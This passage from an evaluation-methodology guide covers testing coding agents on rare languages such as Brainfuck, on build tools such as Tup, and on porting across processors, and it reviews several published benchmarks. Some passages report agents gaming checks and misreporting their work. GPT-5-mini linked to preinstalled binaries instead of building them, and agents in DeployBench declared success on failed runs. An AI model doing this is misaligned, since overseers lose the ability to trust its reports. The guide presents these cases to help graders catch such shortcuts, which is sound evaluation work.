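Researchers can also look for memorisation without running an agent. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models an issue and the name of its project, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed to change. Among issues that didn't mention a file path or an import, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified, 50% of more recent ones from the same projects, and 47% of those from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas.

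The drop from 70% to 50% within the same projects suggests that o3 knew something about the particular tasks, beyond the general layout of the code. But people had screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess. Such differences matter even more for RefactorBench, another comparison set. Its requests average 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 451 in SWE-bench Verified, so we can learn little about memory from low scores there.

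Guessing is less of a problem when the model has to reproduce code. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions each fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the model's five-token sequences appeared in the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, that share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on more recent issues from the same projects. Given only the lines before each change, the same model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks. The researchers ran this second test only on SWE-bench Verified, so it's unclear how many exact matches a model would get by predicting short, obvious changes.

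OpenAI used a more aggressive method, giving GPT-5 the benchmark's answers and up to 15 turns to get other models to reproduce them, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django's username-checking patterns when given little more than the task's identifier, which is very strong evidence that it had seen the fix. But OpenAI published individual examples without reporting how many tasks each model could recall, and a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to solve the task without having seen it.

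For Halden, memorisation matters most in the controls. Suppose an agent would pass 70% of a set of public Python tasks on skill alone but passes 80% because it remembers some of the fixes. If it passes 50% of the Tarn tasks, the measured gap is 30 points instead of 20. Halden can avoid most of this by drawing its controls from its own private Python projects or by writing new ones. To check for memorisation, it can then give the model each request without the code and ask which file needs to change. A correct answer may be a lucky guess if the request concerns fuel prices and the file is called `fuel.py`, but a correct answer that includes an obscure internal name would be a good reason to replace the task.

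## Building tests in unfamiliar programming languages

Halden's best sources of Tarn tasks are its interpreter, its manual and 96 real changes from the past year. But most evaluators have no private language, and even Halden may want a test that it can share, or run on a hosted model without sending out its pricing rules. The alternatives to a private language differ in how sure evaluators can be that a model hasn't seen them, and in how much they resemble ordinary work.

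| Kind of language | Evidence of rarity | Interpreter and manual | Likeness to real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private in-house (Tarn) | Never published, though it may resemble public languages | Exist inside the company, but the manual may be thin or out of date | It is the real work |
| Invented for the test | Did not exist when developers trained the model | The evaluator writes both | As close as the evaluator makes it |
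| Esoteric (Brainfuck) | Very few public repositories | Free and fully specified | Low |
| Legacy (COBOL) | Differs by language, so needs checking each time | Free compilers for many, but mainframes are hard to imitate | High for firms with old systems |
| Merely uncommon (OCaml) | Fewer repositories than Python, but still plenty | Good | High |

### Uncommon languages

Uncommon languages need the least preparation because evaluators can reuse existing problems. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) adapts the date-stamped programming-contest problems of LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark, to 12 languages. Some of the original tests call a Python function directly. Rewriting those tests for every language can introduce mistakes, so they were converted to plain-text input and output. For example, a program reads "5 2" and has to print "10", so the same tests can grade programs in any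 language. The researchers checked about 500 tasks by hand and found none in which a feature of Python changed the problem.

The gap between languages depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 66.3% of the problems in Python and 63.1% in Rust, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% in Python but only 2.8% in Rust. Rust has a lot of public code, so one would not have predicted OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's low score from repository counts. Most likely, the two models' developers trained them on different mixes of languages.

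A low score can also result from a mismatch between the model's programs and the test harness. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with type annotations. The model is very unlikely to know one and not the other. Perhaps its JavaScript programs read their input in a way that the harness didn't support. When a model scores much lower in one language than in a closely related one, evaluators should read some of the failed programs before calling the language unfamiliar.

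Ivanova and colleagues tested models without tools and chose their languages partly for popularity, so their results cover only the mildest distribution shift. For rarer languages, they point to Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, which reuses some of the same problems in Lua, R, Julia, OCaml and Fortran.

### Legacy languages

The most prominent recent result on legacy code comes from *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), a set of hundreds of tasks built by Factory, a company that sells a coding agent called Droid. COBOL accounts for 46% of the tasks and Java 7 for 32%, and the rest use BASIC, C89, Fortran or assembly. Factory tested 12 combinations of model and agent, including its own, and pass rates ranged from 16.9% to 42.5%. The same models score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

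COBOL was the hardest language, accounting for 31 of the 44 tasks that no model solved. Tchourakov and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that produce no error message. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125. The program compiled, ran, printed plausible totals and passed 24 of the 29 hidden tests. A mistake in Java more often causes a crash, and the error message shows the agent where to look.

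That explanation is plausible, but Factory also claims that the language itself is the bottleneck, which its data can't establish. The COBOL tasks also involve packed decimal numbers, old character encodings and records with fixed-width fields, all of which might cause an agent to fail in Python too. An evaluator could test this by keeping a COBOL task's input and output files unchanged and asking for the program in Python.

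Factory's strongest evidence on this point is that agents translated Fortran into C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran, which suggests that they read Fortran better than they write it. But these were different tasks, and Fortran makes up only 5% of the benchmark.

The article also says that agents' ability to fix or write COBOL is "near zero", which is hard to reconcile with the 34.8% COBOL pass rate it reports for the best model. Factory has published only ten sample tasks, so outsiders can't check the results. Factory's finding that Droid beat the model providers' own agents most needs independent confirmation.

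A company with old systems can still copy the design if it has real data formats, a compiler in a container and hidden tests that compare output byte for byte. For a hardware language such as Verilog, a circuit simulator would replace the compiler, and the tests would compare signals.

### EsoLang-Bench

Esoteric languages are ones that people designed as jokes or puzzles. Sharma and Chopra used five of them:

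| Language | How a program works | Public repositories | Best score without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and arrows steer execution around it | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to functions | 25 | 1.2% |
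| Shakespeare | Characters in a play assign numbers to each other with insults and compliments | 11 | 2.5% |

The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. The easiest involve tasks like adding two integers, and the hardest require classical algorithms, such as one for finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. One of the researchers assigned the levels before running any model. Each problem has six tests, and a program must produce exactly the right output on all six.

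Five models wrote programs with a manual for the language but no tools of their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one in each. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest level. The best result was GPT-5.4's 9 out of 80 in Befunge-98.

GPT-5.4 had help solving those nine problems. In three of the five prompting methods, the model's program ran in the interpreter and the model could revise it up to five times. The feedback included the inputs and expected outputs of all six tests, but the model still failed on 71 problems.

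Solved examples helped even less. Sharma and Chopra report that adding three to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but their results table shows a gain of only 0.25 points, from 26 solutions in 2,000 attempts to 31. The examples were problems from the benchmark, such as printing "Hello World". If those problems still counted towards the score, the models had been given some of the answers, so evaluators should take their examples from outside the graded set.

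Examples may help more when a language resembles one the model knows. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a terse language derived from Python. Tarn that looks like YAML is probably closer to that case.

The way programs failed also differed by language. When GPT-5.4 had only the manual, most of its failed programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 ran but gave the wrong answer. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of attempts failed before they could run. Evaluators should record whether each program ran, since a test in which nothing runs measures only whether the model can learn the syntax.

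The 0% in Whitespace may partly reflect the interpreter. Sharma and Chopra describe the language as ignoring all visible characters, but they report in their error analysis that their interpreter rejected programs that contained any. Models often wrapped their programs in formatting marks or added a sentence in English. Those programs might have failed even if the interpreter had ignored visible characters, because the spaces between English words would have counted as commands, but the rejections make it impossible to know.

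### The same languages with tools

Three months after the first version of EsoLang-Bench, a second experiment gave nearly the opposite impression. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents. They dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order in one session. It had a workspace for files, a one-page reference card for the language, and unlimited runs of the interpreter. It could submit three programs for each problem, and could see how many of the six hidden tests had passed but not what was in them.

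| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
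| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The six agents' scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python, and 88.4 points in the esoteric languages. Sonnet scores one point higher than GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 33 points lower in the esoteric languages. The Kimi row is slightly doubtful because the paper's appendix identifies the model as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which doesn't match the name in the table. Without Kimi, the range in the esoteric languages would still be 75 points.

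GPT-5.4 scored 6.2% in Brainfuck without tools and 98.8% with them. Its training data was presumably the same in both experiments, so a shortage of Brainfuck in that data can't by itself explain the low score.

What the strongest agents did was avoid writing Brainfuck. To see why, take one small step of a program, adding the number in cell 3 to the number in cell 7. Starting from cell 0, the code is

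`>>>[->>>>+<<<<]`

To add cell 3 to cell 7, a Brainfuck program starting at cell 0 moves right three cells. Then, until cell 3 reaches zero, it subtracts one, moves right four cells, adds one and moves back four. A single missing arrow makes the program change the wrong cell, and a real program has thousands of arrows. Instead of writing Brainfuck directly, Opus and GPT-5.4 wrote Python programs that printed it. In Python, an agent can write a function such as `add(3, 7)` that generates the right number of arrows, then reuse it in later problems. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and nothing in the agents' instructions suggested it.

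On the fourth problem, adding two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed all six tests.

When the researchers banned generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98. The researchers enforced the ban by removing shell access, so some of the drop may come from losing other uses of the shell, such as scripts that try many inputs at once. When the agents had to write their generators in JavaScript instead of Python, they did almost as well, solving 63 and 77, so they needed a familiar language but not Python in particular. On the project's web page, Sharma and colleagues report that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare.

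Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, about six times its best score without tools. That improvement can't be attributed to any one change, because the agents also had more attempts, a different manual and the chance to reuse earlier work.

The weaker agents struggled mostly with carrying out the strategy. With a written description of the method, taken from Opus's sessions, Sonnet still solved 12 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 5 to 8. Sharma and colleagues also supplied a small library of working Python functions for managing cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers. The library contained no solutions to the problems. With it, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, but Haiku solved only 7.

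Testing a model without tools and testing an agent built on the same model can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it can handle a language. Halden plans to use an agent, so it should test one, with whatever helper libraries its own developers have. If Halden tested only models without tools, it might reject an agent that would have worked.

Halden also has to decide whether the agent may use a script to generate Tarn code. Nobody maintains Brainfuck programs, but Halden's developers will have to read and change the agent's Tarn files next year. A file produced by a Python script might pass every hidden test and still be useless to them. Halden could run the Tarn tasks once with generators allowed and once with direct editing required, leaving the shell available both times so that nothing else changes.

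### Are esoteric languages too strange?

People design in-house languages like Tarn to make some job easier, but Brainfuck and Whitespace were designed to make programming hard. One could therefore object that an agent's failure in those two languages is weak evidence of how it would do in Tarn.

Sharma and colleagues reply that the artificiality is useful. Esoteric languages are public, fully specified and easy to run, and a program can grade the answers, so they allow a controlled test of whether an agent can learn during a session how an unfamiliar language behaves. The researchers don't claim that the languages matter for business or that models have never seen them.

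This is a good answer to the charge that the experiment is pointless, but it doesn't show that the scores carry over. Much of Brainfuck's difficulty has nothing to do with its rarity. A programmer who had used it for years would still lose count of the arrows, and would probably write a generator too. Tarn is difficult for other reasons. Its manual may omit rules that everyone at Halden knows, and a price may depend on a file in another directory. But the agent can read hundreds of existing Tarn files, while the agents in the experiment started with an empty workspace.

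Sharma and Chopra face a related objection, that the esoteric versions are too hard. They answer that models have solved olympiad mathematics problems and helped to improve known algorithms, so difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero. But success on hard problems doesn't show that models can handle hard languages, which is what the objection is about. Sharma and Chopra concede that a firm conclusion would require inventing a language with syntax of matched complexity and varying how much of it appears in the training data.

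The results still support a modest use of esoteric languages. Tests in these languages separate agents that can build their own tools from agents that can't, which familiar benchmarks hardly do. They won't separate the best agents for long, because GPT-5.4 has already solved 319 of the 320 problems. Halden could use them to shorten a list of candidates, but it shouldn't use them to predict a pass rate in Tarn.

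### Inventing a language

Inventing a language gives evaluators the strongest evidence that an agent hasn't seen the language before, and it lets them choose how unusual to make it. They can also include the features that matter in real work. For example, Halden could invent a small language called Dray that has ordinary arithmetic and one unusual rule.

The first step is the grammar, which defines what counts as a program. In this one, a vertical bar means "or" and curly brackets mean "any number of times":

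```
program   = { statement }
statement = "ask" name | "show" sum | name "<-" sum
          | "repeat" name { name "<-" sum } "end"
sum       = value { ("+" | "-") value }
value     = name | number
```

`ask` reads a whole number, `show` prints one, and every variable starts at 0. The unusual rule is that in each round of a `repeat`, every line uses the values from the start of the round, and all changes take effect at the end. In Python, each line takes effect before the next one runs.

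Next comes the interpreter, which can be an ordinary Python program. Its treatment of `repeat` takes three lines:

```
for _ in range(values[count]):
    new = {name: add_up(expr, values) for name, expr in body}
    values.update(new)
```

The second line calculates all the new values from the old ones, and the third stores them.

The manual has to contain everything a newcomer needs. The manuals in EsoLang-Bench are about 80 to 140 lines long and cover the commands, how a program runs, worked examples and common mistakes. Dray's manual would include the `repeat` rule, an example, and a note that nothing runs if the number of rounds is negative.

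Halden should run every example in the manual through the interpreter. One of the sample Shakespeare solutions that Sharma and Chopra published contains the line "You are 72", which the reference card in the later experiment lists as invalid. Either the rules changed between the two experiments or one of the documents is wrong, and an agent that followed the wrong one could fail because of the document's mistake rather than its own.

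The problems can be translations of Python ones, graded with plain-text inputs and outputs as in Multi-LCB. Here is one: "A container's storage fee rises by a fixed amount at the start of each day, and the customer then pays the new fee. Read the number of days, the old fee and the daily rise, and print the total." In Python, the main part of the solution is

```
for _ in range(days):
    fee = fee + rise
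    total = total + fee
```

An agent that hasn't absorbed the manual might translate this line by line:

```
repeat days
  fee <- fee + rise
  total <- total + fee
end
```

In Dray, the second line inside the block adds the old fee, so every day's charge is too low by one rise. A correct program is

```
ask days
ask fee
ask rise
repeat days
  total <- total + fee + rise
  fee <- fee + rise
end
show total
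```

With 3 days, an old fee of 10 and a rise of 2, the customer pays 12 + 14 + 16 = 42. The line-by-line translation gives 10 + 12 + 14 = 36. Six hidden tests might look like this:

| Days | Old fee | Rise | Correct total | Line-by-line translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 42 | 36 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | −3 | 12 | 21 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 5,550 | 5,450 |

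The wrong program's output is off by the number of days times the rise, so it passes the third and fourth tests, where that product is zero. It would pass every test in a suite that used only zero rises. It is a good habit to write the most likely wrong answer for each problem and check that it fails at least one test.

Someone who didn't design Dray should then solve every problem using only the manual and the interpreter. This shows that every problem has a solution and that the manual is sufficient. In EsoLang-Bench, one author did this for most of the problems but not all. The paper argues that the rest are solvable because the languages are Turing-complete, meaning that any computation is possible in them in principle. That doesn't guarantee that anyone could write the program in reasonable time. The version of Dray above isn't Turing-complete. It has no conditions, text or lists, and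 a full suite would need all three.

The Python control uses the same descriptions and the same six tests. Halden can easily add a second control by changing the interpreter so that each line in a `repeat` block takes effect at once, as in Python. This separates the effect of the new syntax from that of the unusual rule more cleanly than any existing language could. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the tasks in Python, 85% in the modified Dray and 60% in the original. Then the new syntax accounts for about 5 points of the drop and the unusual rule for about 25.

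Researchers could also use Dray to run the experiment that Sharma and Chopra asked for, by training copies of an open-weight model on zero, 1,000 or 100,000 Dray programs and testing each copy on the same problems. Any improvement would measure the effect of familiarity directly, because the language and the problems would stay the same.

The main drawback is that tests in Dray are less realistic than tests in Tarn. Halden can narrow the gap by giving Dray the features that cause trouble in Tarn, such as prices that combine rules from several files, but with different names and symbols. It should still keep some real Tarn tasks in the suite to see whether the agents rank in the same order in both languages.

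### Unfamiliar libraries and changed interfaces

A smaller shift is to keep a familiar language but use an unfamiliar library or platform. An agent that writes excellent Python may never have seen Halden's library for booking containers. Sharma and colleagues cite two evaluations from Convex, a company with its own platform for building applications. The evaluations documented failures on rules specific to such platforms.

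An unknown library and a changed version of a known one test different habits, because an agent has an obvious reason to read the documentation for the first but may assume it already knows how the second works. The in-house `get()` function that raises an error when a page is missing is an example of the second. To build such a task, Halden can copy a public library, change one behaviour, document the change and keep the function's name. The original library is the control. At least one hidden test has to exercise the changed behaviour, in this case by requesting a page that doesn't exist, or an agent that never noticed the change will pass.

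## Building tests with unfamiliar build tools and environments

In many languages, code has to go through a build tool before it can run. The tool reads a build file, which lists the project's parts and what each part depends on. The tool then fetches outside libraries, calls a compiler to translate the source files into machine instructions, and links the results into a runnable program, or binary. Make and CMake do this for many C and C++ projects, and Gradle does it for most Android apps.

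Any part of a build can be unfamiliar to an agent. The tool may be rare, like the one at Halden. The code may be old enough to rely on things that compilers now reject. The program may have to run on another type of processor. Even with an ordinary tool, the instructions may be missing or omit a library that the original developer already had installed. Public benchmarks cover old code, other processors and poor instructions fairly well, but they contain few rare tools, so Halden will have to write those tests itself.

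### Obscure projects built with ordinary tools

CompileAgentBench, an early test of whether agents can build software, uses 100 well-known projects with an average of more than 8,000 GitHub stars. But 99.88% of C and C++ projects on GitHub have fewer than 500. Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Build-Bench*, therefore took a random sample. The team, from Arizona State University, left out copies of other projects, coursework and anything with fewer than 50 stars, then drew 385 projects. That is the number needed to estimate a percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence:

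1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.16, rounded up to 385

People with experience in systems research then tried to build all 385 projects and succeeded with 148, which became the test set. The team also listed the binaries each project should produce. With 148 projects, the margin of error grows to about 8 points.

Every method started with a fresh copy of the project in a container, an isolated Linux environment with little software installed. These are some of the results:

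| Method | Model | Produced any binary | Produced every expected binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblage (fixed rules) | none | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| GHCC (fixed rules) | none | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| One list of commands, no feedback | GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.4% |
| One list of commands, no feedback | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.9% | 37.2% |
| CompileAgent | GPT-4o | not reported | 50.7% |
| OSS-Build-Agent without retrieval | GPT-4o | 56.8% | 38.5% |
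| OSS-Build-Agent without retrieval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.1% | 64.1% |
| OSS-Build-Agent with retrieval | GPT-4o (mean of three runs) | 70.2% | 53.0% |
| OSS-Build-Agent with retrieval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.2% | 67.6% |

OSS-Build-Agent, the team's own agent, runs a set of commands, reads the errors and tries again. "Retrieval" means a model first searches the project's documentation and linked web pages for build instructions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between methods are still informative. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better when it could see its errors.

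CompileAgent, which another group had developed, scored 89% on CompileAgentBench. On Build-Bench it scored 50.7% according to the paper's results table, or 49.7% according to its text. Rare build tools can't be the main reason for this drop, since most of Build-Bench's 148 projects use common ones (Make, CMake or Autotools). Obscure projects tend to have worse documentation, which would slow down a person too. Models may also have memorised how to build well-known projects. Nobody compared people's results on the two sets, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity.

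An agent's score also varies by chance from run to run. OSS-Build-Agent scored 45.6%, 54.7% and 58.8% in its three runs with GPT-4o and retrieval. If Halden ran two agents once each and their scores differed by ten points, it would have little reason to prefer the higher-scoring one.

### The projects that nobody could build

Zhang and colleagues dropped 237 of their 385 projects, or 62%. Some contained nothing worth building or were for another operating system. Others lacked essential files, depended on libraries that nobody could install, or produced errors that the experts couldn't fix.

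Dropping projects with nothing to build makes sense, but dropping those the experts could not build is harder to justify, because it removes many of the worst environments, which a test of unfamiliar environments should include. It also changes what the score means. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result was 67.6% of the 148 remaining projects, which is 100 projects, or only 26% of the original sample. An agent might have built some of the 237 excluded projects, but the benchmark doesn't test them.

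One project that stayed in the test set was a ten-year-old computer vision program that used names since removed from OpenCV, an image library. The agent read the compiler's errors, replaced `CV_LOAD_IMAGE_COLOR` with `IMREAD_COLOR` throughout, and got the program to build.

Halden could put services that its own developers can't build in a separate list. Getting one running would be a real success for an agent, but a failure means little because the task may be impossible. These tasks therefore shouldn't count towards the pass rate.

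### Other processors and old code

Most PCs and servers use x86_64 processors, while phones and recent Macs use ARM processors, whose 64-bit version is called aarch64. The two types use different machine instructions, so developers have to build a program separately for each, and code written for one may not build for the other.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?*, tested whether models could fix such failures. Their benchmark, also called Build-bench but unrelated to the Arizona State one, contains 268 Linux packages that built on one type of processor but failed to build on the other. The models could read and edit files and request new builds, in up to three rounds of 20 tool calls.

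GPT-5 repaired 63.19% of the 163 packages that had failed on aarch64, up from 36.81% after the first round. With a single attempt and no tools or feedback, it repaired 6.13%, so here too a test without tools would have been a poor guide to what an agent can do.

In the other direction, GPT-5 repaired 29.52% of 105 packages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models know more about moving software to ARM because the industry has been doing a lot of it. The second set of packages may also be harder, since the two directions involve different packages. Some of the failures have little to do with processors. One package needed Python modules that its build file didn't list, and the researchers attributed eight failures to problems such as power loss on the build machines. To isolate the processor's effect, an evaluator should use the same package, compiler version and libraries on both processor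 types, and read the error to see whether the processor caused it.

*CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) made a familiar task much harder by changing one sentence. It reported results in September 2025 for 19 models on 15 tasks, including one to build a set of Linux utilities from 2003. The models succeeded in 96% of attempts to build curl, a program for fetching web pages, but in only 2% when asked for an ARM64 version with all its libraries built in. Only Claude Opus 4.1 managed the harder version, using 36 commands to download four libraries, build each for ARM and link them together.

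The best models could already solve nearly all of CompileBench when it came out. Willison (2025), in his post *CompileBench*, noted that Opus 4.1 had solved every task within three attempts, and that two other models had solved 93%. However, a score that allows three attempts doesn't show how often a single attempt fails. If 19 models averaged 2% on the ARM task and only one ever succeeded, that one succeeded in roughly 0.02 × 19 = 38% of its attempts. A developer who wants a working build the first time would care more about that figure than the 100%.

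### Deciding whether a build succeeded

In the Build-Bench results, the success rate depends heavily on what the oracle counts as a successful build. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no retrieval, 83.1% of builds produced some binary, but only 64.1% produced every expected one, a difference of about 28 of the 148 projects. A failed build can leave half-finished binaries behind, or it can build a bundled library but not the main program.

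Even the stricter check only compares file names. In CompileBench, GPT-5-mini couldn't build the old Linux utilities, so it filled the results folder with links to the versions already installed on the machine. A check of file names might well have accepted these links, but Grabowski's checks caught them. The checks for curl tested whether the program reported the right version number and could fetch a web page.

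A complete rebuild isn't enough either. For one package in the cross-processor benchmark, GPT-5's successful repair included the option `-fpermissive`, which makes the compiler accept some code it would normally reject. That may have been harmless, but a successful build doesn't show whether it was.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for running the program, and it also tests newer models. Its 51 tasks are based on research code published between 2008 and 2025. Each agent got the paper, the code and a fresh Linux machine, and had 10 to 60 minutes to get the code working. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 47.1%, Gemini-3.1-Pro on 27.5%, Grok-4.20 on 11.8% and GPT-5.4-Mini on 7.8%. A reference script passed all 51, so every task was possible.

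Wang and colleagues checked each result in two stages. First, a program looked for common errors such as crashes and missing packages. If it found none, a second check looked for the output of a short version of an experiment from the paper. Of the 181 failed runs, 99 passed the first check and failed the second. With the first check alone, 173 of the 255 runs (68%) would have passed, instead of 74 (29%).

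The agents made the same mistake when they checked their own work. In 60 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own and reported success. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex was setting up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It tested the installation on a toy model and reported that it was done, but the paper's experiment needed a package the agent hadn't installed.

*SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with three specialised setup tools. The tools' own measures put their success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher than an independent check did. For EnvBench, 90% of repositories passed a check that looks for missing packages without running the code, but only 38% passed the independent check.

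The researchers' own system, SetupX, keeps notes on errors it has fixed in other projects and saves snapshots of the container so it can undo a bad repair. It set up 92% of 100 Python repositories, compared with 73% for Claude Code running the same model, and it still set up 82% without the notes. But the results were judged by two language-model agents that the researchers designed, and SetupX contains a checker that does some of the same things. It may therefore be better suited to those judges than Claude Code is.

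Halden should write a check that runs each program, since its pilot has only 20 pairs of build tasks and there is time to do so. Language-model judges are useful when nobody has time to write a check for each project. For old projects, Halden could also use the original developers' tests. According to *RELAY* (2026), the RepoRescue benchmark does this by letting agents change the source code of old Python and Java projects and then running the projects' historical tests.

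### Porting a project to a rare tool

To test agents on an unfamiliar build tool, Halden can port a working project to that tool and keep the original as the control. Halden's in-house tool is the obvious choice for internal tests. For tests it can share, Halden needs a tool with a public manual but few users, such as Tup.

Suppose Halden has a small C program, `quote`, that prices a shipment. The fuel rates are in a table, `rates.csv`, and a script turns them into a file called `rates.h` that the program includes. In Tup, each rule gives the inputs, the command and the output:

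```
: rates.csv |> python3 make_header.py %f > %o |> rates.h
: quote.c | rates.h |> gcc -c %f -o %o |> quote.o
: quote.o |> gcc %f -o %o |> quote
```

Here `%f` stands for the input and `%o` for the output. In the second rule, the single bar marks `rates.h` as a file that the command needs but doesn't compile separately. The control has the same rules written for Make:

```
quote: quote.o
	gcc quote.o -o quote
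quote.o: quote.c rates.h
	gcc -c quote.c -o quote.o
rates.h: rates.csv
	python3 make_header.py rates.csv > rates.h
```

Halden should first save a container with fixed versions of the compiler, Python, Make and Tup, so that a run next month uses the same environment. This is harder in large company repositories, where old toolchains can expire. Next, it should confirm that both versions of the project build and print the same prices.

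Halden then breaks one thing in the project. For example, if it deletes `rates.h` from the rule for `quote.o`, a fresh build fails with either tool. The agent gets the broken project, the tool's manual and a request to fix the build. The correct repair differs only in syntax between the two versions.

To grade the result, the harness copies the agent's source and build files into a fresh container, deletes any binaries, builds the program and runs it. With a 10% fuel surcharge, a €1,000 shipment should cost €1,100. The harness then changes the surcharge to 12% in `rates.csv`, builds again and checks that the cost is now €1,120. This second build would catch an agent that had run the script by hand, saved `rates.h` as an ordinary file and removed the rule that generates it. Its program would build and print €1,100 even after the rates changed.

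Halden should give the agent the same number of builds on both versions, rather than the same number of minutes, so that a slow tool isn't mistaken for an unfamiliar one.

### Taking broken builds from the project's history

Halden can also make tasks from its own past changes, 60 of which involve build tools. Son, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automating Android Build Repair* for AndroidBuildBench, a collection of 1,019 broken builds from 43 Android projects. They made 486 of these by taking a working version of a project and returning only the build files to an earlier state, so the files no longer matched the code. Each of these 486 has a known solution, which is to restore the build files. The researchers hid the project's history from the agents, which could otherwise have used it to undo the change.

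The method requires a version of the project that builds on the evaluator's machine, so it leaves out projects that never build there. Son and colleagues examined 184 tasks by hand and found no failures involving Android's tools for C and C++ code. Such failures often come from a mismatch with the machine. Halden would need to add them deliberately, for instance by installing the wrong compiler version.

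Diagnosing a fault and repairing it are also different skills. *ComBench* (2026) separates them with two tests. In one, a model gets the exact location of the fault and writes a single repair. In the other, an agent starts with only the compiler's error messages. If Halden's agent did well in Tup when told which rule was wrong but badly otherwise, better error messages might help it more than a better manual.

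The agent's tools can matter as much as the project's build tools. Son and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro either a general command line or three dedicated commands for building the app, running any Gradle task and switching the Java version. It repaired 54.3% of the builds with the command line and 74.0% with the dedicated commands, even though the command line could do everything they could. Telling it how to do the same things from the command line raised the score only to 58.9%. If Halden's developers plan to give the agent a dedicated build command, the test should include one for both the novel tasks and the controls.

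### What network access changes

Network access lets an agent read documentation and download missing libraries, and some tasks are impossible without it. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 could not have built the ARM version of curl offline unless someone had supplied the four libraries.

Build-Bench provides the closest evidence on how much documentation helps. OSS-Build-Agent with o3-mini produced every expected binary for 48.0% of the projects without retrieval and 63.1% with it. Putting the correct instructions directly in the prompt raised this to 68.2%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 3.5 points from retrieval, and Qwen3 Coder fell from 57.4% to 34.2% with it. These results don't isolate the effect of network access, because retrieval also read files inside the project and the agents could download packages with or without it.

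Open internet access also makes results harder to repeat, because a library may change or disappear between runs. The agent may also find the answer online, which is a problem for many other kinds of task too. The simplest arrangement is to block the internet and supply the manual and a local copy of every package a reasonable solution might need. Halden should include some packages that the reference solution doesn't use, or the list will give away the answer.

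If Halden's developers will let the agent use the internet at work, a second run with internet access would be worthwhile. The effect on the gap depends on the tool. The agent can look up Tup online, so access may help it more with Tup than with Make, which it already knows. It can't look up Halden's in-house tool, so access could widen the gap there. Suppose the agent passes 80% of the Gradle controls and 60% of the in-house tasks without access, and 88% and 61% with it. The gap grows from 20 points to 27, even though the agent does better on both.

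## Building tests in very large repositories

Halden's main repository has five million lines of code, more than ten times the average for SWE-bench projects. No developer or agent can read all of it before making a change. Many changes are still easy, so Halden first needs to work out what makes the others hard.

### What grows with a repository

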